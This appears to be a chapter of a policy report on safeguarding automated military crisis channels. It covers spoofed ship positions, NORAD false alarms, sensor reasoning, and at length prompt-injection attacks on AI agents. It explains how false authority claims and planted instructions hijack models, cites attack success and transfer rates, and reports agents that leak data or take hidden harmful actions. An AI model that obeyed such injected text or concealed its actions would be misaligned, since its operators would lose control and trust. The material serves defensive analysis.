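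| Sensor | False satellite signals make the craft calculate its position 20 kilometres off. | Nothing. The craft signs the wrong position. | Radar or a satellite image |
| Record | Someone changes the position in the American database. | It reveals a change made after signing, but not one made before. | The original reading, taken straight from the sensor |
| Interpretation | The images are accurate, but an AI model labels the craft a missile boat. | Nothing. The system signs the wrong label. | A person or a different model examining the same images |

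A state can send false data without meaning to. Its AI model can mislabel a boat because someone crafted an image to mislead the model, or because its training data included few similar boats. Whatever the cause, a check works only if it uses evidence that the error hasn't affected. Comparing two copies of a database, for example, won't reveal a sensor error recorded in both.

### Ships that weren't there

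The best public record of false position data comes from shipping. Large ships on international voyages use the automatic identification system (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, mainly to avoid collisions. Websites show these broadcasts on live maps. AIS messages have no digital signature, so the system is much easier to deceive than a military channel should be. However, signatures wouldn't have prevented every case below.

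The tanker *Skipper*, which the US Coast Guard boarded in December 2025, had sent false positions for two reasons. On July 5 of that year, outside interference with satellite navigation made it appear to sail in circles at an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. A few hours later, its crew probably began faking its position, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026). A radar satellite passed over that night and found no ship at the reported position, although the *Skipper* is 333 metres long. From late October to early December it appeared to drift off Guyana, but a photograph from November 18 shows it at a Venezuelan oil terminal.

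A signature from the ship would have been valid in both July incidents. The incidents also show that a state accused of lying could easily blame interference, and that an honest state might struggle to prove it was a victim. Governments already face this problem. In September 2026 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese research ship of faking its position near the Philippines' northernmost islands, as gCaptain's *Philippines Accuses Chinese Vessel of Spoofing Location in Northern Waters* (2026) reports.

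Satellite navigation interference is common enough to make the excuse believable. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) describes a Georgia Tech study that found 22 places where spoofing is concentrated. Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day in November 2026, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the receiver usually loses its position and the crew know that something is wrong. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, and the position shown may look normal.

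AIS sometimes shows ships where there are none. In February 2021 nine Swedish warships appeared on AIS maps as if on manoeuvres, and the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst, found a pattern in those messages that genuine ones lacked and searched a global database for it. The search found nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels with suspicious tracks over eleven months, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. Bergman compared the tracks of 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, with satellite images taken at the same time, and in every case the images showed no ship at the reported position.

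Some of the fake tracks showed NATO ships inside Russian territorial waters. On June 18, 2021, one showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odessa to within two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* reports that live webcams showed both ships in Odessa, about 180 miles away.

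Five days later the *Defender* did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* suggests that Russia might have faked the earlier track to build up evidence of hostile intent, or just to make mischief. Nobody has established who faked it. A machine that kept a history of the destroyer's movements and had no access to the webcams would have recorded two approaches to Crimea when there had been only one.

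A message can also be checked against the physical limits of the equipment that received it. A coastal antenna normally picks up AIS signals from at most about 60 miles away, and a satellite from about 1,500 nautical miles, according to Global Fishing Watch. One of the false naval positions was off Kiel in Germany, but the antenna that supposedly received it was in Poland, more than 300 miles away. Similar reasoning helps when real ships appear in absurd places. Bergman's *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes* describes ships that appeared to be circling near San Francisco while they were thousands of miles away.

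A more recent fake shows how little time there may be to check. Around November 21, 2026, an Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan* appeared to be passing the American naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that the monitoring group TankerTrackers said within hours that no such ship existed, and that satellite images showed nothing on the reported route. The next day, President Trump said that any Iranian ship trying to break the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea".

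Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) carried the correction on November 22, but gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the false tanker was still signalling on the 23rd. A correction published elsewhere doesn't stop a false signal. An automated channel would therefore need its own way to mark a source as discredited, or each new message would look like new evidence.

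### The attack that existed only on screens

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning screens of NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software that was testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent the simulation to the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

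The display automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. In a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded to the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explains how officers exposed the error. Two of the command centres also received readings directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the warning satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had detected none.

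Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared. Brown also wrote that nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert.

Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounts in his memoirs that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. The aide called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski would have telephoned President Carter. The National Security Archive dates the call to the 1979 alarm, while Kimball dates it to another alarm in June 1980.

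Brown concluded that the safeguards had worked, and they do seem to have exposed the error, because officers had evidence that didn't pass through the faulty display. If every command centre had relied on the display alone, they would all have seen the same false attack, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, because officers might have been quicker to launch bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night or the two countries had been in a crisis.

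The June 1980 alarms had a different cause. NORAD's computers routinely sent command centres a message showing "000" missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so the message showed first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that the sensors showed nothing. The Pentagon blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip. An automated crisis channel will also need routine messages to show that the link works, and no single wrong digit should be able to turn one into a warning.

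After the 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked whether an American false alarm could start a chain reaction if Soviet warning systems detected American forces going on alert. A defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

An automated channel could make a false alarm more or less dangerous, depending on which data it carried. If NORAD had shared its display in 1979, a Soviet computer would have received evidence that the United States believed it was under attack and might be about to retaliate. Sharing the satellite readings would instead have provided evidence that American sensors showed nothing. A state passes on fewer of its own faults when it shares data taken closer to the sensor.

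### What two alarms are worth

The officers in 1979 trusted several sensors over one display. Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence if a single cause can make them all wrong. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given occasion is 1 in 10,000, and that two sensors each detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm on 1% of occasions without an attack. These figures are invented, but they can be used to calculate the probability of an attack when both sensors give an alarm.

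Consider 100 million such occasions:

- There is an attack on 10,000 of them. Both sensors give an alarm on 99% × 99% of these, or 9,801.
- There is no attack on the other 99,990,000. If the sensors fail independently, both give a false alarm on 1% × 1% of these, or 9,999.

The probability of an attack is therefore 9,801 / (9,801 + 9,999), or about 49.5%, even though two excellent sensors agree. Attacks are so rare that both sensors giving a false alarm at once is about as common as both detecting a real attack.

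Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single spoof triggers both sensors. That adds about 99,990 false double alarms, bringing their total to roughly 110,000. The probability of an attack when both sensors sound falls to 9,801 / (9,801 + 110,000), or about 8%. The sensors are as accurate as before, but most of their joint alarms now come from spoofs.

The same method shows what a third sensor of equal quality would add:

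| Evidence | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% |
| Two alarms, with independent failures | 49.5% |
| Two alarms, when one spoof can trigger both | 8% |
| Three alarms, when one spoof can trigger all three | 9% |
| Three alarms, when the spoof can't reach the third sensor | 90% |

A third sensor adds a lot of assurance if it is immune to the spoof that can deceive the first two, and almost none otherwise. A state deciding what to buy should therefore focus more on which attacks could deceive its existing sensors than on improving their accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. The same calculation applies to any other common-cause failure. For example, two AI models trained on the same images may misread the same unusual boat.

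When a working sensor detects nothing, that is also evidence. With these figures, an alarm from one sensor and no alarm from the other cancel out exactly, and the probability returns to 1 in 10,000. But the absence of an alarm counts only if the sensor is known to be working, because a jammed sensor also shows nothing. This is why it mattered in 1979 that the satellites and radars were operating normally.

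The least reliable figure in the calculation is the starting probability of an attack, which nobody can measure. In a severe crisis it might be 1 in 100, in which case two alarms would mean a 90% chance of attack, even allowing for a spoof. But a third party that wanted to start a war would also have more reason to try a spoof during a crisis. If the chance of a spoof also rose to 1 in 100, the chance of attack would fall back to about 50%. A system that raises its estimate of an attack in a crisis without also raising its estimate of deception will overestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

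### Proposals for checking agreements on AI

Researchers have designed similar systems of layered checks for possible treaties on AI. The problem is to verify what a rival does with its AI chips without seeing its secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
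- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance by itself, which is a stricter standard than having six partial checks. As with the third sensor, the layers back each other up, so someone who breaks the chips' security still has to deceive the power meters and keep the staff quiet.

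Inspectors use the power meters together with a sample check. A data centre declares which programs it ran, and inspectors rerun part of that work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, they add up the computing needed for all the declared work and compare the total with an estimate from the power readings. A large gap could mean that the centre ran something it didn't declare.

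*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check where a chip is. Trusted servers around the world send the chip a question and time its signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip can seem further away by delaying its answer, but it can't seem closer. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another computer near the server can then answer in the chip's place, and the real chip could be anywhere.

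Baker and colleagues say that inspectors still need tests to detect code and data designed to deceive them during their partial rerun, and that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. Until research makes substantial progress, cheats could probably get around the checks that rely on chips and attached devices. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of their methods need years of research, though physical inspections could often replace them.

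Fujimoto and Benz raise the more basic objection that AI has no test for harmful behaviour comparable to the physical measurements that nuclear verification relies on, which independent experts can check. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, for instance, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. The objection applies more to judging what a model will do than to counting chips, which is physical work.

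For a crisis channel, judging the model is the harder and more relevant task. Baker and colleagues' proposals cover thousands of chips running for months, but the software in one stray craft might run on a single chip. Even with a perfect record of how the United States trained that software, a Chinese captain wouldn't know whether the craft was about to turn. The principle that the checks shouldn't share a weakness still applies.

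### Sharing early-warning data

Rival states might recognise false alarms more easily if they could see each other's missile-warning data. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre for this purpose, but it never opened, so it is unknown how well the exchange would have worked.

Shared data would probably help less with the most frightening alarms, those that suggest an attack by the country sending the data. Suppose a Russian radar detects what looks like a missile from an American submarine, and the American data show no launch. The United States would send the same data if it had launched an attack, so the Russians would learn very little. If the missile seemed to come from a third country, the United States would have much less reason to lie, and its satellites could give Russia a valuable second view.

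A common-sense objection is that sharing data teaches a rival what to fake. Russia knows when and where it launches its own missiles, so it could compare that record with the American data to work out which launches the Americans miss and how quickly and accurately they detect the rest. After a few years, it would also have a large collection of genuine American readings, which it could use to forge convincing copies.

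Bergman's search for false ships raised a smaller version of the same dilemma. Global Fishing Watch published the results without detailing the message pattern that identified the fakes, but it did reveal that only coastal antennas, not satellites, had picked up the false tracks. Readers needed that detail to judge the findings, but a careful forger could use it to make more convincing fakes.

A state can reveal less by sharing only the time and general area of each launch. Its rival can then check less, and the summary may contain errors introduced after the sensor took its reading, as the NORAD display did. A state can also keep at least one good sensor out of the exchange. Its rival would then know less about how to deceive that sensor, so the sensor could serve as the third one in the calculation, though it would reassure only the state that owns it.

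Russia could also adapt Simmons's sealed station by installing its own tamper-proof sensors in American silos, each reporting at short intervals that the missile was still there. During a false alarm, those reports would be far better evidence than an American denial, because the Americans couldn't forge them. The reports would also reveal nothing about American warning satellites. If the silo locations were secret, the two sides would need a signature scheme that couldn't hide the ten bits needed to identify a silo. The sensors couldn't rule out an attack from submarines.

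## Guarding the receiving system against hostile or unfamiliar input

Authentication and cross-checking protect a state from forged messages and false readings, but a rival can also send an authentic message that makes the receiving system malfunction. Every program that accepts outside input runs some risk of this. The risk is greater on an automated crisis channel because the most likely attacker is also the legitimate sender. A state can't block its rival, as a bank could block a customer who sent it hostile files, without losing the channel.

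### How a message can change what its reader does

Ordinary software keeps its instructions apart from its data. If a program that plots ships receives the wrong number, it will plot a ship in the wrong place, but unless the code has a flaw, the number can't change the program. A language model, however, receives its operator's instructions and the text it has to read as one sequence of words, and nothing in the sequence reliably marks which is which. A sentence in a message can therefore work as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which deals with AI in hospitals, describes this as a structural feature of language models rather than a fixable bug.

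If the Chinese system reports a ship's position and adds, under "remarks", that the American system should treat all further positions as already verified, a language model reading the report might comply.

Software can search for crude injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that claims of authority are much harder to catch. In one of their examples, an assistant reads an email requesting a travel refund and stating that the head of department has approved it. Nothing in the wording is suspicious, and if the approval is real, the assistant should act on it.

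To test this, they created 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had authority to reply. Given a random email of each kind, one detection program rated the email with the false claim as more suspicious only 43% of the time and another did so 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

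Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking some genuine messages. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the request if it were true. A receiving system that can't check such claims will let in some attacks if it accepts them and block some genuine messages if it rejects them.

The argument is informal, but it applies directly to a crisis channel. "Keep five kilometres clear" is an instruction from a rival that the receiving system is supposed to act on, so a rule against following instructions in messages would defeat the channel's purpose. However, the argument assumes that the system reading the message has no evidence of its own. Designers can supply some, such as radar readings and a list of instructions both governments have agreed to accept.

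Images and signals can mislead a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, in a different way. A simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each point in an image by a weight and adds up the results. If 10,000 points each change by an amount too small to see, and every change pushes the total in the same direction, the classifier can label a missile boat as a fishing boat. The same can happen with radar or sonar data. A rival that sends a photograph of its boat over the channel controls every point in the image, whereas it can alter only the boat if the receiving state takes the photograph. Researchers have been trying to prevent such attacks for more than a decade. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break the published defences.

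### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models. The models were working as agents, which could take actions such as sending email or changing code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a crisis channel, an officer who supervised the system by reading its summaries would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks.

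Even at a success rate of 0.5%, attackers can get through by trying repeatedly. The competitors eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and for every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. The success rate also depends heavily on the setting. In figures VentureBeat reported for the later Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed when the model was writing code under tight restrictions, but when it was operating a computer through the screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

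Added defences lower these rates by very different amounts. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a test of layered defences on several models, in which a content filter alone cut the attacks' success rate from 73.2% to 41.0% and the full set of layers cut it to 8.7%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic combined Claude Opus 5 with one layer that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions.

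| Test | Attacks that succeed without added defences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Several models (*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*) | 73.2% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, by the 200th attempt (VentureBeat) | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 browsing the web (The Decoder) | 3.7% | 0% |

The tests in the table used different attacks, so its rows don't measure progress from one model to the next. But newer models are harder to hijack. In a separate test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The table's zero comes from 129 scenarios, too few to rule out a true rate of about 2% in similar ones.

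Progress against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the model as the company's most robust yet on an outside test of prompt injection. It also reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expected attackers to move towards such claims as cruder methods stopped working.

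A determined attacker would also study the defences. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had blocked almost every attack in their developers' own tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A rival intelligence service would certainly adapt its attacks, and if the receiving system used a publicly available model, the rival could practise on its own copy without anyone seeing the failed attempts.

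The defender of a crisis channel has two advantages. A real attacker would usually know less than the competitors, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Each attempt over the channel would also leave a signed record, so the sending government would have to explain the message even if it blamed a hacked terminal.

### When the other side is also an AI agent

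Most of these tests hid hostile text in a web page, email or file. On a crisis channel, hostile text could come from another agent that adapts its approach during the conversation. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) gave an AI assistant access to a client's private files and had it deal with an outside agent that sold travel, property or insurance. The outside agent tried to extract private information or get the assistant to do something the client didn't want.

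Averaged over the three businesses, GPT-5 gave away the information in 85% of attempts and took the unwanted action in 60%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave away the information in 73% but took the action in only 11%. Models that did better work for the client also tended to leak more, probably because good work and leaks both depend on using the client's details. The attacks often came after two or three turns of ordinary cooperation and used official language such as "standard protocol".

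In a crisis, the Chinese system might send a query about how long an American ship will wait before firing, so that it can plan a safe turn for its own craft. The query would be relevant and polite, but a truthful answer would reveal a military secret.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) tested bargaining more directly, with a competition in which 253 participants wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over matters such as the price of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Its counterparts rated it in the bottom 4% of agents. The best all-round agent prepared thoroughly and had protections to stop others from reading its plans.

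Every agent in that competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the attack might well fail against a current model. The organisers were studying negotiation, and a participant who worked for an AI negotiation company found that hacking the other side was an effective way to get good terms for a chair. Governments in a crisis would have far more to gain from such an attack, so the incentive to try one remains.

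### Failure without an attacker

A brittle system can also fail without an attacker. Its training data will contain very few real crises, and the next crisis is likely to bring several kinds of unfamiliar input at once.

A system that learned from everyday traffic might mistake a naval exercise for preparations for war, because ships on exercise gather, stop transmitting and practise attacks. A system that learned from many exercises could make the opposite mistake, because almost every gathering of warships in its data would have ended harmlessly. A classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of categories, so it may confidently label a new type of armed drone a "speedboat". Damaged sensors also produce patterns that working ones never did, and sensors are most likely to be damaged during fighting.

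An overall accuracy score can hide all this. Suppose the US Navy tests a system on 10,000 routine events and 10 from crises, and the system gets 99% of the routine ones right. Its overall score is 99.0% if it also gets every crisis event right, and 98.9% if it gets every one of them wrong. The navy should therefore score the crisis events separately, but ten are too few. A system that gets one crisis event in five wrong still has about an 11% chance of passing all ten. Invented crises can add to the number, although their writers have to guess what a real one would look like.

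In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test, training a model to resist prompt injection backfired under new conditions. They compared Meta's ordinary LLaMA-3.3-70B model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist such attacks. The user asked only for a summary, so neither model should have sent anything. On the neutral emails, which contained no false claim of authority, the ordinary model sent a reply in 50% of cases and SecAlign in 85%. The researchers suggest that SecAlign's training may have suppressed reactions to typical attack phrases without teaching it the limits of what a user had authorised.

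SecAlign also flagged only 55% of the attacks in a set of 4,300 emails with more conventional attacks, while the ordinary model flagged 90%. Both models correctly sent nothing. A military that bought the hardened version for a crisis channel would have had fewer warnings and more unauthorised replies. Both models are weak by current standards, but a stronger model could also face conditions in use that its makers didn't train it for.

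Scarce data also make a system easier to manipulate. If it has only a handful of real crises to learn from, a few forged ones could change its behaviour considerably. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that a rival could corrupt the data behind AI in nuclear command systems, which might paralyse decisions or cause escalation.

### The same crisis in different words

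Language models can give different advice when only the description of a crisis changes. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some escalation scenarios in their nuclear benchmark. The added sentences said that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The share didn't change significantly for the other five models.

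Some of that rise may be reasonable, since a threat to a state's survival is relevant. But the order of the options also had an effect, though it should be irrelevant. In the arms-control scenarios, the researchers listed "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" in random order, and Meta's Llama 4 chose the second option 65% of the time. Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. On a channel between Washington and Beijing, the advice might therefore depend on whether the system read the original message or a translation.

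If one alarming sentence makes a model more aggressive, a rival's routine message could do so by accident, and a third party that wanted a war could do so deliberately. Operators can give the model the same facts in several wordings and send the case to a person when the answers differ. This takes more time, and the answers may all agree and still be wrong.

### What the defences cost

Four kinds of defence suit a crisis channel, and each gives up something different.

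| Defence | What it stops | What it costs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields in place of free text | Instructions and persuasion in the wording | Anything the form has no field for | False values in the right format |
| A small, formally checked reader | Malformed messages that exploit flaws in the code | Specialist work, repeated when the form changes | Mistakes in the specification |
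| Separate systems for reading and acting | Orders from a hijacked reader | Flexibility, and time if a person approves each step | Misleading summaries |
| Cross-checks between different models | Errors that only one model makes | More computing, and delay when the models disagree | Errors that the models share |

Restricting messages to fixed fields has the best test results. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) placed a converter between the two agents in the *ConVerse* test. A language model turned each incoming message into a form, and an ordinary program then deleted anything the form didn't allow. The program also replaced names with labels such as "hotel_3", so that a hotel's name couldn't carry an instruction. Together, the converter and a filter that made the client's private data less detailed cut GPT-5's rate of unwanted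 actions from 60% to 3% and its rate of information leaks from 85% to 10%. The quality of its work mostly held steady or improved.

Abdelnabi and colleagues needed a language model to convert messages because commercial agents write freely. If two governments agreed on a form, the sending system could fill it in, and the receiving side wouldn't need a language model for those messages. The researchers used software to derive their form from example conversations, but few examples of real crisis exchanges exist, so the governments would have to write theirs largely by hand.

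Statements of purpose, such as the American assurance to Moscow in September 2001, fit none of the form's fields and need a separate route to a person. The form still lets false values through, and the researchers concede that it may make them slightly harder to spot by removing pushy or peculiar wording that might have aroused suspicion. About three-quarters of the remaining unwanted actions involved valid offers that suited the seller better than the client. Similarly, a rival's offer to hold fire for ten minutes can be correctly formatted even if the rival wants the time to move its missiles.

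The program that reads the form can have ordinary flaws. If it expects 20 characters and receives 2,000, careless code may write the excess over other parts of the computer's memory, and attackers have long used such mistakes to take control of machines. Formal checking means proving mathematically that the code meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. This is practical for a short program that reads six fields, but nobody has a comparable proof for how a large language model will respond to free text. Even for the short program, the proof won't catch mistakes in the specification itself, such as treating yards as metres.

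Separating the system that reads messages from the one that controls the ships limits the damage if the reading system fails. The first can do nothing but read messages, and the second receives only checked fields. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an assistant cut off from outside content will also ignore genuine approvals. This is a serious problem for a travel assistant, whose users can't foresee everything it might need to do. It matters less for two navies that have agreed on a short list of manoeuvres, but more if they want their systems to bargain.

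A person could approve each action, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that defences involving people add delay. The person would also need to see the original message, because a hijacked reader could hide the attack in its summary, as the models did in the competition.

### Why a second model may make the same mistake

One precaution is to compare how different models interpret a message. If an American model and a Chinese model read the same message and only one treats it as an order to stand down, something is wrong. As with sensors, this check works only if the models tend to fail on different messages.

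Dziemian and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between models by rerunning successful ones on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model tested, succeeded against each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. The other models included both Chinese and American ones, so a different national origin offered little protection.

This overlap makes a cross-check by a second model much less effective. Suppose attacks beat the stronger model once in 200 attempts and the weaker one once in 20. If the failures were independent, an attack would beat both once in 4,000 attempts. If 44% to 81% of the attacks that beat the stronger model also beat the weaker one, an attack beats both about once in every 250 to 450 attempts. The second model then reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 2 at best, instead of 20. The real reduction could be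 somewhat larger, because 44 attacks is a small sample and competitors could reuse attacks that had worked on another model.

Models probably share weaknesses because they are trained in similar ways. Developers use much of the same public text and similar methods for teaching models to follow instructions, an ability that prompt injection exploits. In the competition, one family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Models are also likely to share blind spots about crises, since they were all trained on accounts of the same few. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers, but a government that chose two models because their answers on policy differed could still find that one message fooled both.

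A third or fourth language model would do little about such a common-cause failure. A short program that compared the stray craft's reported position with the destroyer's own radar should help more, because it would never read an instruction hidden under "remarks".

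## Keeping human judgement independent of the machine's advice

Human review can guard against a message that has fooled an AI system, because people don't share the system's training. But officers who see the system's answer before forming their own may repeat its mistake, and their approval is then not an independent check on the message.

### How much safety a reviewer adds

Suppose the American system drafts 10,000 messages, 500 of them (5%) wrong, and an officer reviews each one before it goes out. If the officer judges independently and misses 20% of the errors, 100 wrong messages reach the Chinese side, or 1% of all drafts. If the officer tends to defer to the system and misses 70% of the errors, 350 get through, or 3.5%. In both cases the American government could truthfully say that an officer had approved every message it sent.

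The reviewer's habits can matter more than the machine's accuracy. If engineers cut the error rate from 5% to 2%, but the officer, impressed by the improvement, starts accepting 70% of the errors instead of 20%, the share of messages that go out wrong rises from 1% to 1.4%. Some evidence supports this pattern. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

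People who have to approve things frequently can also stop checking them. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. An officer who has to approve a position report every few seconds would probably form the same habit, so requiring a person to approve every message could weaken the review of the few that matter.

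The officer can also be too suspicious. If the officer blocks 10% of the 9,500 correct messages, 950 true reports never go out. Losing those reports to catch 400 errors is hard to justify if they are warnings about stray craft, but acceptable if they are threats.

All these figures concern messages that an officer sees. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also describes errors in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. These may be harder to prevent on a crisis channel. If the American system wrongly classifies a silent craft as not worth reporting, it produces no draft for the officer to review.

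### Experiments with advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to view each picture.

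In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers told participants that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested or still in testing. In fact, the researchers decided at random whether the recommendation would be right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the chance of a change depended on how much the participant knew about AI:

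| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing and reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and using AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with no background in AI tend to distrust it, people with a little trust it too much, and people with a lot trust it about the right amount. The percentages of changed answers don't show this alone, because they include mistakes corrected after good advice. Another result gives the conclusion some support. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

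In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't, while the other group changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

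This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training was the reason. The cadets had scored much higher in practice, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background but could not rule out other differences between people who choose West Point and people who don't.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates distrust. They counted anyone who didn't change an answer as rejecting the advice. The 45% seems to include many rounds in which people were right from the start, because the number of rounds analysed roughly equals the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

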